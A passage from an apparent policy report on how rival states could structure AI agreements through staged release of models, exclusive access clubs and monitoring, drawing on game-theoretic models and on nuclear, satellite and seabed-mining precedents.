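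Real states cannot count discoveries like this. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A rule covering all research more than a year old would be easy to write into a treaty, though a one-year gap might matter much more in some fields than in others.

### Why paying the laggard can fail

Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail, though it looks simpler than sharing technology with it. A single large payment fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can also fail, since the leader keeps all its discoveries and moves further ahead.

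Suppose the laggard would give up racing even without payment once it was six discoveries behind. The leader would then stop paying. At five behind, the laggard knows that one more discovery by the leader will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and sees no point in paying at five either. The same reasoning applies at four, and so on back to the start.

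In the model, this happens when discoveries come quickly and the breakthrough is far away. When discoveries come slowly, payments can last so long that the laggard is content to take them, and in some cases a deal works only with cash.

Stafford and Trager mention interface access in passing as another way to compensate a laggard without teaching it how the technology works. They do not model it, but their argument about payments seems to apply here too. A country that uses a foreign model through an interface gets the benefits while its own developers fall behind. After a few years, it may have no credible threat left if the supplier cuts it off. The supplier can easily withdraw this access, so the recipient has reason to ask for some knowledge of the technology as well.

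### When one side can cheat unseen

In two extensions of the model, one state cannot observe the other. In one, the laggard can do research secretly, but it cannot make much use of its findings without revealing the research, and an accident would also reveal it. Some laggards would cheat, so the leader would not share with them. But if the breakthrough is far off, or accidents are likely or severe, the laggard does better by waiting for the leader's discoveries.

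In the other extension, the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, so the leader has to share on fixed dates. This can also work, but it is fragile. An unlucky leader may have nothing new to share on a given date, and the laggard then ends the deal because it cannot tell bad luck from cheating.

These results are encouraging for two governments that distrust each other, since a deal can survive even when one side has no monitoring. However, neither extension covers the case where neither side can monitor the other, and real AI programmes may be secret on both sides. The model also assumes the laggard can restart its research at full speed at any time, but after several years of restraint, its best researchers might have moved to the leader's companies.

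### How large the first step should be

In Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (1999), partners who do not know whether they can trust each other begin with low stakes and raise them gradually. A partner that only wants to cheat may do so early, when it can cause little damage, while trustworthy partners continue to higher stakes. For AI, this suggests first giving a new recipient a model with strong safeguards.

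Kuang, Liu and Wei (2025), in *Incentivizing Knowledge Transfers*, reach almost the opposite conclusion about the first step. In their model, an expert trains a novice who may later compete with the expert, and a third party that benefits from the training pays for it. Neither the expert nor the payer can commit in advance, so if the expert taught everything at once or the payer paid everything up front, the other would have no reason to do their part.

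The best arrangement for the payer starts with the largest possible transfer, which the expert makes before being paid anything. The payer compensates the expert for each transfer as soon as it can see the result, and the expert then makes another. Suppose each unit of knowledge raises the payer's yearly income by 2 and lowers the expert's by 1, and both value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. The payer will then pay for each transfer only if the next is at least five-ninths as large. The transfers together cannot exceed what the expert knows, so the first can be at most 44 per cent of it. The next three are about 25, 14 and 8 per cent, and ever smaller transfers continue indefinitely.

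The two theories differ because they address different fears. Watson's partners do not know each other's character, while Kuang and colleagues' players fully know each other's motives and worry only that the other will stop cooperating once it has what it wants. A leading AI state would probably have both fears about a rival but mostly the second about an old ally, so it might reasonably give the ally more access in the first step.

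Kuang and colleagues see their pattern in the joint venture that General Motors (GM) and the Chinese carmaker SAIC formed in 1997. GM contributed much of its know-how at the start, and the local government supported it for years with cheap land, tax incentives and public purchases. SAIC launched its own brand in 2006, but GM had still not handed over some key technologies by 2012. The case fits the theory well, but it would probably fit many other theories too, since a company protecting its market has reason to hold something back.

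States can also join an agreement in steps. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argue in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that an agreement can demand more of its members if it starts with the most willing states and admits others later. Suppose six states would accept up to 12, 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 weeks of testing before they deploy a new model. An agreement among all six can require only two weeks, while the three most willing could agree on eight and ask later members to accept the same. This works less well if the reluctant states are the dangerous ones, since eight weeks of testing in Canada, Norway and Finland, for example, would do little about a race between the United States and China.

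### A schedule with four steps

Suppose a supplier offers a state one step of access to a model each year: an interface with all safeguards, an interface without cyber safeguards for named agencies, the right to fine-tune the model, and finally the weights. To use invented numbers, each step is worth 10 to the state, which in return stays out of a banned line of research at a loss of 4 a year. The more access the state has received, the more it gains by breaking its promise. If it does, it keeps the access it has but gets no further steps.

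| Recipient breaks its promise | Access received | Cost of restraint so far | Gain from breaking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after step 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| after step 2 | 20 | 4 | 6 | 22 |
| after step 3 | 30 | 8 | 12 | 34 |
| after step 4 | 40 | 12 | 20 | 48 |
| never | 40 | 16 | 0 | 24 |

The recipient does best by complying until it has the weights and then breaking its promise. Starting small exposes only recipients that cheat early, so good conduct over the first three years is poor evidence of what the recipient will do in the fourth.

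A supplier that foresees this will not hand over the weights. The third step then becomes the last, and the recipient gains more by breaking its promise after that step (34) than by keeping it (18). If both sides reason this way, the supplier offers nothing.

One remedy is for the supplier to keep sending updates, with no last step, for as long as the recipient complies. Suppose the updates are worth 10 a year. If the recipient takes the gain of 20, it loses all future updates, so it prefers to comply if it values a benefit next year at least 80 per cent as much as the same benefit today. A government that fears a war within months may not be that patient.

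Another remedy is to make earlier steps revocable. In the example, breaking the promise becomes unattractive only if the supplier can take back more than 24 of the 40. The supplier cannot recall model weights, so if the schedule ends with their release, the supplier loses its leverage just when the recipient gains most from cheating.

Controls built into AI chips could make more of the steps revocable. In *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss AI chips with a built-in security processor that can prove how the chip was used or block forbidden uses. The chip's rules could expire unless the parties renewed them. Another option is a ratchet that only allows the rules to become looser. This would reassure recipients that the supplier could not tighten the rules later, but it would also prevent the parties from adding a restriction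 if they discovered a new danger. And if one state found a way round the chips' controls, it could gain a large advantage over rivals still bound by them.

The supplier can also cheat. It could accept three years of restraint and then withhold the fourth step, perhaps for a security reason it does not disclose. Smaller and more frequent steps limit what either side can lose this way.

### When a leader would join

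A state that expects to win a race may not want any agreement. Aarne and Petrie give a simple condition. If cooperation is worth 1 to a state, and both losing and a catastrophe are worth 0, it prefers the agreement as long as

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × its chance of winning < 1

They suggest 1.5 as a reasonable figure for the value of winning and 10 per cent for the chance of catastrophe. A state would then stay in the agreement if its chance of winning by cheating was below 74 per cent. The same condition applies to a state deciding whether to join, but a leader starts with a better chance of winning. With an 80 per cent chance, racing is worth 1.08 and the leader stays out. If the leader instead thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, racing is worth 0.96 and it joins.

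The laggard can also change the leader's mind by offering concessions, such as accepting more inspections or waiting longer for each step. In the example with a 10 per cent risk, these concessions would have to make cooperation at least 8 per cent more valuable to the leader.

As Aarne and Petrie acknowledge, the condition probably makes agreement look easier than it is. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, so racing is less frightening to them than the formula implies. The result also depends heavily on the value assigned to winning. If that value is 2 instead of 1.5, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above 37.5 per cent.

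### Why an agreement ages

A schedule that suits both states in its first year may not suit them in its third. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which two countries, one six months behind the other, stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Both keep installing chips during the pause, so the later a secret programme starts, the more computing power it has and the less time it needs to catch up with the leader, even though the gap in capability has not changed.

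In Gan's example, undetected cheating is worth 3.2 to a country, cooperation 2.5 and an open race 1. A 32 per cent chance of being caught before its secret programme catches up is enough to remove the temptation to cheat. The less time inspectors have to find the programme, the more monitoring they need, and the cost of that monitoring reduces the value of cooperating.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
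|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

After month 18.9, cooperating is worth less to the countries than the open race, so they would stop paying for the monitoring. They could keep cooperating until month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much, but would never start if it cost twice as much.

A follower needs less time to catch up when its computing power is closer to the leader's. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and at the basic monitoring cost, no agreement is possible. An agreement between the United States and China may therefore become harder to keep as the two get closer in computing power.

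There is little reason to trust the exact dates, because Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations. The game also assumes that overtaking a paused rival is decisive, even though in his simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final milestone first. With the scenario's own 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. In the first months a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. With a 25 per cent risk, the agreement lasts only about three days. The shrinking response time is a more robust result, because it depends only on growing computing power and a fixed gap.

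The shrinking response time also affects what a leader can safely share. In the calibration, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Steps that pass on more of this knowledge would narrow the gap and leave even less time to respond to cheating. By contrast, if the agreement in Gan's model commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader does, cooperation becomes safer and therefore more valuable, and the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 25.5. A leader might therefore share safety techniques first and capability in later steps, if it can separate the two.

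### Control first or disarmament first

The best-known attempt by rivals to agree on steps failed partly because they disagreed about the order. In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear activities. According to the speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the control system was working and penalties were in place.

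The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. He wanted a ban first, with all bombs destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government was asking the other to take its risky step first.

Under an earlier American report, on which Baruch had built his plan, the United States would give the authority its know-how, then its plants, then its nuclear material, and only at the end its military laboratories and finished weapons, according to a history published by the IAEA. The authority's first task would be to survey the world's uranium, so foreign staff would have entered the Soviet Union early. Baruch's own plan also insisted on a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this feature of his plan a "hidden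 U.S. veto". The United States could have stopped halfway, having given up little and learned a great deal about Soviet resources.

Baruch also saw that sharing could shorten the time available to respond. He estimated that another country might need several years to build a bomb from nothing, but only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants. This is the same problem as in Gan's model, except that the agreement itself would have supplied the plants.

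The State Department had considered a more flexible order in December 1945, in which one stage could begin before the previous one was complete. Overlapping stages might have let both sides make concessions at about the same time. When the commission voted in December 1946, ten members supported the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

The plan failed for more reasons than the order of its steps. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes, including growing mistrust and conflicts elsewhere, would each have been enough to make the plan fail, and they write that by mid-1946 both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Soviet documents in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or even desirable.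 The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so in terms of the sharing model, it may have been too close behind to accept restraint.

### Civilian reactors in return for no bombs

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, is the closest real case to the sharing model. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Article IV commits all members to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy.

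The superpowers' original plan did not include this exchange. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the transfer of nuclear weapons to other countries. Many states without the bomb objected that they were giving something up for nothing, and from the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised the draft. Stafford and Trager attribute this compromise to how far the other states were from having a bomb. Several could have built one within a few years, so the nuclear powers had reason to offer something, but most were far enough away to accept the offer. India and Israel, which were close and had strong reasons to want a bomb, never joined the treaty.

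The treaty also has no final step after which members have nothing more to gain by complying. A member that builds reactors still needs fuel, parts and advice, and risks losing them if it starts a weapons programme. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s.

It is hard to know how much of this restraint resulted from the offer of technology, because many members also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally or feared sanctions. Dane Swango, in a 2014 article on the treaty's design, argues that the United States was not committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty and was willing to help some states outside it. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in *Supply to Deny* (2020) that most major suppliers made their help conditional on commitments to such restraint only after India's nuclear test in 1974, and that some states then joined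 the treaty to get that help. The exchange probably influenced some states' decisions, but only after suppliers enforced the conditions.

The 1994 agreement between the United States and North Korea shows how a staged deal can break down when the most valuable items come late. North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for two modern reactors and yearly deliveries of fuel oil. It would receive the reactors' key nuclear parts only after inspectors had settled doubts about its past activities. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year. Each side could say that the other had failed to deliver first. The agreement had still delayed plutonium production for about eight years.

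For AI, the main difficulty is finding an equivalent of the civilian reactor, something a state wants year after year but cannot easily turn into what it has promised not to build. Specialised models for medicine or weather forecasting might qualify. General-purpose models would fit less well because the same model can help with both permitted and forbidden research.

### Satellites and a date for renegotiation

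The United States led in communications satellites in the early 1960s, but it could not run a global telephone service alone, because every call needed a ground station at the other end. In August 1964 it set up Intelsat with a group of mostly Western countries, on terms that strongly favoured the United States. The American company Comsat managed the system and held 61 per cent of the votes. Its share would fall as new members joined, but not below 50.6 per cent.

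The partners accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The 1964 agreement called for a report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and negotiations ran from that year until 1971. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board, and an international staff was to take over management from Comsat by the end of the decade.

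In Intelsat's first years, the leading state had control while its lead was greatest, and the others had a set date on which they could ask for more. This is a useful model for an AI agreement, because a leading state might more readily agree to renegotiate on a set date than promise to hand over a particular system. It would not have to decide years in advance what will be safe to share.

The United States also used access to rockets to limit competition with Intelsat. When France and West Germany needed a launch for their Symphonie satellites, Washington insisted that they not use the satellites commercially. The satellites went up on American rockets from 1974, but the condition strengthened the European case for building an independent launcher, Ariane. Demanding restraint in return for access can therefore push a capable partner to develop the technology itself.

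The comparison with AI has limits. Intelsat's partners had bargaining power because the United States needed their ground stations and telephone traffic. A state that leads in AI needs its partners less, though it may want their markets, electricity or chip-making equipment. The satellites were also much less dangerous than the most capable AI models. The Soviet Union, the main rival, stayed out of Intelsat and founded a competing organisation.

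### Which safety techniques to share first

If sharing safety techniques helps an agreement last longer and sharing capability makes it end sooner, a release schedule should begin with techniques that make a recipient safer without making it stronger. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) studies this problem for nuclear weapons. One example is the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from using a weapon without a code. A rival with such locks is less likely to start a war by accident, but explaining the locks in detail may reveal how the sharing state's own weapons work.

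Ding argues that how a government can share a technique depends largely on how complex it is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech or a short document. In 1962 an American defence official publicly described the principle of such safeguards, partly so that the Soviet Union would hear of it. Sharing a complex technique requires long contact between specialists, who have to pass on practical experience that nobody has written down. They need to trust each other, and they may give away more than they intended.

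In the 1990s American and Russian specialists worked closely together, and the United States supplied equipment such as strengthened containers and railway wagons to protect Russian warheads in transit. This equipment made theft and accidents less likely without improving the warheads. But exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories stopped at the end of the decade amid American accusations that China had stolen warhead designs.

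AI safety techniques differ in a similar way. These are judgements about typical cases, since nobody has measured how much capability each technique passes on:

| Technique | What else the recipient might learn |
|---|---|
| Incident reports and emergency contacts | Very little, if they leave out technical details |
| Rules for protecting weights from theft | How the supplier's own defences work |
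| Tests for dangerous abilities | Which abilities to aim for |
| Filters that block dangerous requests | How to get round them in the supplier's own models |
| Training methods that make a model follow instructions reliably | How to build a more useful model |

A leader could share techniques from the first row with a rival immediately. Tests require more care, but the leader could share the general method and withhold the most dangerous questions. Training methods are the hardest case, because a model that reliably does what its users want is both safer and more valuable, including to an army. A leader might share them only with states whose models it was willing to improve, or wait until the methods were widely known.

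As in the race models, a government that trusts its new safeguards may deploy a model it would otherwise have kept in the laboratory. The early steps of a schedule should therefore also require the recipient to test the model with the new safeguards and show the supplier the results before receiving more technology.

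## Exclusive access: rewarding members and shutting out others

Besides releasing a technology in steps, a leader can reserve it for members of an agreement, so that a state has to join and keep the rules to get any access. Economists have studied this kind of reward for decades, mostly in connection with the environment, and several AI treaty proposals rely on it.

### Why a benefit for members can hold an agreement together

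Safety agreements attract free riders. If nine states test their AI models carefully, a tenth is safer too, even if it tests nothing. Members can fix this by tying the agreement to a club good, a benefit that many can share but that members can withhold from outsiders. James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) used a swimming pool as an example.

Suppose ten states consider a rule that requires longer testing. Each state that follows it pays 4 a year and makes all ten, including itself, safer by 1. If all of them follow it, each ends up with 10 − 4, or 6. But a state that drops out saves 4 and loses only 1, so it is better off by 3 outside, however many others stay. Now suppose members also get early access to new models:

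gain from joining = value of members' access − value of the best alternative − 3

If access is worth 8 and there is no alternative, a state gains 5 by joining. If outsiders can download an open-weight model worth 3, the gain falls to 2. If that model is worth 6, the state is better off by 1 if it stays out.

The threat of expulsion can also make members comply. A member gains 3 by secretly skipping the testing, and a year's access is worth 5 more to it than the alternative. If it would lose one year's access when caught, it complies only if its chance of being caught is above 60 per cent. If it would lose two years' access, the chance only has to be above 30 per cent.

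Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco applied this idea to environmental treaties in a 1997 paper on research cooperation. A treaty on emissions alone attracts few members because cleaner air benefits everyone, including states that don't join. But states can keep research results to themselves. In the paper's model, a treaty whose members share research only with states that also cut emissions can hold together a larger group than one on emissions alone.

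In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus preferred to penalize outsiders. Members of his proposed club agree on a minimum carbon price and put a tariff on all goods from non-members. In his simulations of 15 regions, only agreements with minimal emissions cuts were stable without a penalty. A tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region at a carbon price of 25 dollars a tonne, but far fewer joined at 100 dollars. So a club that demands more of its members has to offer or threaten more. Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which would be a risky assumption about China.

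A threat of exclusion also has to be credible, and it is most credible against states that have little the leading state needs. In *Back to Kyoto?* (2005), Barbara Buchner, Carraro and colleagues asked whether Europe, Japan and Russia could bring the United States into the Kyoto climate treaty by threatening to end research cooperation. They doubted the threat would work, because those countries would still benefit from working with American researchers even if the United States stayed out of the treaty. In AI, the United States would find it similarly hard to shut out the Netherlands, whose company ASML makes machines that chip factories depend on.

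When members value access because others lack it, they have a reason to keep new members out. Suppose each admission makes everyone safer by 1 but reduces the value of each existing member's head start by 1.5. Existing members then lose 0.5 each time and would rather admit nobody. A club built around a military or commercial lead may therefore stay small, even if its safety rules would work best with every state inside. Access for repairing software does not create this problem.

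### Three proposals for AI clubs

The most exclusive proposal is for a single international developer. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that one secure facility be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would forbid large training runs everywhere else, and the facility would distribute the benefits among them, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. Members would also restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that refused to join or broke the rules.

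MAGIC would remove the race between its members because only one developer would be left, but members would give up a great deal. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ computing operations per training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, had already used about 20 times as many, so members would have had to ban models of a size already in use. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments would agree to the proposal.

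They also see a conflict between admitting many states and keeping the research secure. They propose that many states join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. This would create two classes of member. Countries excluded from that research would give up their own frontier industries in return for benefits, with no way to check that those benefits were coming.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, proposes that companies continue to develop AI and states continue to regulate it. A new international organisation would certify national regulators, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits how states oversee aviation. States would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries the inputs for AI.

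Certification requires less of a state than MAGIC does because the state's companies can keep developing models. But its trade penalty would be hard to enforce. For example, customs officers inspecting a car cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design its brakes. The penalty would also hurt a small exporting country much more than the United States or China. Because the proposal covers only civilian AI, it leaves out the military uses for which states most want to be first.

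In a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for frontier AI, Haydn Belfield proposes rewarding members with access to chips. An international agency would certify countries' regulation of frontier AI, and under a "Secure Chips Agreement", members would not export the most advanced chips to countries without certified regulation. Few companies can make such chips, and customs officers can count them. Buyers also need new ones every few years to keep up, so members have a lasting reason to comply.

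By the formula above, restricting chips probably works better than restricting models, because the best alternative to a restricted chip is further behind it than the best open-weight model is behind a restricted model. But a state that obtains chips can train its own models, so certification would have to check what happens inside its data centres. The larger risk is that a state cut off from chips for long enough learns to make them, in which case the penalty would no longer work and the club would have created a competitor.

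### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The closest existing group is Pax Silica, which the US State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips and energy. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed its founding declaration, according to VOA. Bean writes in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that it had grown to 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan by the summer of 2026. He notes that critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

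Membership has depended on more than technical criteria. Asia Times called India's absence from the launch notable, but India joined in February 2026. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, welcomed India and said that the signatories rejected "weaponised dependency" (Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency*). Four months later, the US government cut off foreign users of two American models.

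On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity with nine partners: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. According to a Financial Times report relayed by Anews, Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later, but there is no known confirmation that they did.

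The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". It does not entitle any member to a model, a chip or an access date, so it lacks the benefit that club theory relies on. A government may still hope that signing will improve its chances of getting access from Washington, but it has no clause to cite if it gets none. The EU and several of its members joined Pax Silica in June but did not immediately get Mythos.

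The signatories do agree on keeping technology away from others. They define sensitive technologies partly by what would happen if "hostile actors" obtained them, and they want to cooperate in enforcing each country's rules against "undue access, influence, or control". They also plan five working groups, including one on AI security. On the same day, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to Tseng (2026) in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*.

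Such cooperation could strengthen screening. If Qatar and Singapore apply the same checks to their data centres, a Chinese company cannot avoid them by moving from one country to the other. But the declaration sets no common standard, and it is not yet clear what the working groups will produce.

### What excluded states do

A state outside a club can join it, go without the technology, find another supplier, build its own or try to discredit the club. China has done several of these at once. Tseng reports that Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning, asked about the declaration, called AI a shared asset of humanity and objected to ideological dividing lines and "exclusive groupings". Defence Minister Dong Jun had urged countries in September to oppose exclusive blocs, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China urges AI cooperation as US seeks to retain lead* (2026).

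China has also founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) mentions representatives of 29 countries in its account of the ceremony. President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, and promised to give 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system that warns of dangerous weather. Both offers are useful, but neither is early access to a frontier model.

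Countries can engage with both groups. Kazakhstan was represented at the WAICO signing, and The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists it as a member of Pax Silica. Clubs that compete for members can be tempted to ask less of them, just as suppliers competing for a customer can. Neither group has published strict safety conditions, and neither is known to have lowered a condition to win a member.

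Open American models meant to compete with Chinese ones could also weaken an American club. Treasury Secretary Bessent told a congressional committee in September that more open American models could make Chinese ones less attractive, Hürriyet Daily News reports. That may well be right, but every good open model, American or Chinese, also gives countries a better alternative to joining. The United States can hardly demand much from countries in return for access while giving its models away to keep them from turning to China.

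Several European governments and companies now want to build more themselves. On 3 December, eight large European firms, including ASML, Airbus and Siemens, presented a coalition to reduce Europe's dependence on the United States and China. Its plans include chip design centres, cloud services and AI infrastructure, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026). Commission President von der Leyen said that both countries had restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. The thirty projects presented alongside the coalition are worth just over 3 billion euros, far too little to catch up with the leading AI companies.

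*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Adrien Abecassis, Jonathan Barry and colleagues, suggests a larger effort, in which middle-sized countries pool their resources to build advanced AI together. The members would be countries that fear being shut out of other clubs. Even an unfinished model could help them bargain, since a supplier has to offer better terms to a customer that may soon have its own model.

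It would also add another developer to the race. In the basic race model, adding developers usually raises the risk, though a developer that cares more about safety than about winning might not cut its precautions. Exclusion would give the world a second source of careful research if it led to a well-run European project, but it would make the problem worse if it led several states to rush out their own models.

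### What membership is worth when access can end

The earlier example treated members' access as certain. Suppose instead that the supplier may cut a member off, and that this costs the member 10 on top of the lost access because its agencies have come to rely on the model. The member goes on paying for the longer tests either way. If access is again worth 8, its expected gain from joining is:

| Value of the best alternative | No risk of a cut-off | 10% risk | 20% risk |
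|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| 6 | −1.0 | −2.2 | −3.4 |

With an alternative worth 3, joining is no longer worthwhile once the risk of losing access is above about 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, but after the American order of June 2026 no government could assume that the risk was zero. A supplier that wants members to accept strict safety rules may therefore have to limit its own power to withdraw access.

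A member may also want to leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how states might end or leave an agreement that caps the computing power used to train AI, and reviews major arms-control and environmental treaties. None of these treaties specifies when the treaty as a whole should end. They mostly cover early withdrawal by individual states. Finke recommends letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, because governments are likely to change their minds about AI faster than about most other subjects and may break an agreement they cannot leave.

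The recommended notice period is four months, based on a scenario in which an outsider acquires enough chips to match the leading members and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months, so members could leave and resume development before the outsider finished. Four months is fairly short, since nearly three-quarters of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

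A similar notice period could apply to suppliers, although the paper's scenario is about limits on development. Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months, so a member given four months' notice would wait at most about three months after losing a model for a free replacement. A bank could use the notice period to move its work to another system.

But four months would be much too long if a recipient was leaking the model to criminals. An agreement could allow the supplier to suspend a single recipient at once for a suspected leak, while requiring notice before it cut off a whole country. It could also borrow a condition from some arms-control treaties, which require a withdrawing state to disclose the extraordinary events behind its decision. This would not prevent disputes. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from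 the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

A member that has received weights could also wait out the four months, then keep the model and no longer be bound by the rules, so a club that relies on the threat of expulsion should offer interface access first.

### Pioneers on the seabed

States have already tried using a treaty to give early investors priority in seabed mining. Parts of the deep Pacific floor are covered with polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock containing nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1970s companies from several rich countries spent heavily on exploring them, while a United Nations conference negotiated who owned the seabed beyond national waters. The conference decided that this seabed was the common heritage of mankind and that an international authority would control mining there.

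In 1982 the conference passed a resolution to protect "pioneer investors". The main conditions and benefits were:

- A company or state enterprise from an industrial country qualified if it had spent at least 30 million dollars on seabed work by the end of 1982. Developing countries had two years longer.
- A pioneer got the exclusive right to explore its area, and later priority over other applicants for permission to produce. Only the authority's own mining company, the Enterprise, ranked equally high or higher.
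- It had to propose an area large enough for two mines. The authority would reserve half for the Enterprise and developing countries.
- It could not get approval to mine until the state that sponsored it had joined the convention.

The last condition made priority a reward for membership. A collection of documents from the International Seabed Authority (2022) lists six pioneers registered by 1993: France, China, India, Japan, Russia and Interoceanmetal, a mostly Eastern European group. The United States, home to several of the most experienced companies, voted against the convention. One of its objections was that miners would have to make their technology available to the Enterprise.

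The United States could stay out because it had an alternative. A 1980 law allowed it to license its own companies, and it issued four exploration licences in 1984, according to Alberts and Alegría in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*. In 1994 the convention's members rewrote the mining rules to accommodate the United States, dropping the compulsory transfer of technology, but it still did not ratify the convention.

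The 1994 agreement also gives the authority two years to finish the necessary rules once a state says that one of its companies intends to apply for permission to mine. If the authority misses this deadline, it must still consider an application and may approve it provisionally. Nauru, a Pacific island state with about 12,000 people, invoked this clause in mid-2021 for a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm.

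The deadline passed in July 2023 without finished rules. Members then missed their own new target of 2025, and the authority delayed the rules again in July 2026, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. No company has yet applied to the authority for permission to mine. So the clause pressured more than 160 members for one company's benefit without producing rules or a mine. An AI agreement should specify what happens when a deadline passes, but a promise to consider applications anyway gives an impatient applicant a reason to hope the rules stay unfinished.

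In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for mining in international waters, and The Metals Company applied through a new American subsidiary soon afterwards. In January 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) combined the applications for exploring and mining into one procedure. The Metals Company applied the next day and increased the area it wanted to mine from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres, according to The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Parts of that area overlap with areas for which the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga hold contracts from the international authority.

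Other companies followed. Alberts and Alegría found that the Pacific areas companies have requested or received from the United States now equal about half the area the authority has put under contract there since 2001, and that some overlap with areas reserved for developing countries. The countries least able to afford their own exploration may therefore lose the most when a powerful state acts alone.

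As of early December 2026, NOAA had not announced a decision on The Metals Company's application. The company said in November that it expected one by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). Van Dyke, a commentator who favours mining, reports in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* that a senior NOAA official promised a first mining permit within twelve months. A regulator that promises a permit before finishing its review sets itself the kind of deadline that seems to have led to worse decisions about medicines.

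American officials argue that mining is a freedom of the high seas and that they can regulate it responsibly. The authority and the European Commission dispute that the United States can authorise mining on its own, and conservation groups are suing NOAA over its handling of the application. Alberts and Alegría also quote concerns that American permits could trigger a premature start to commercial mining anywhere.

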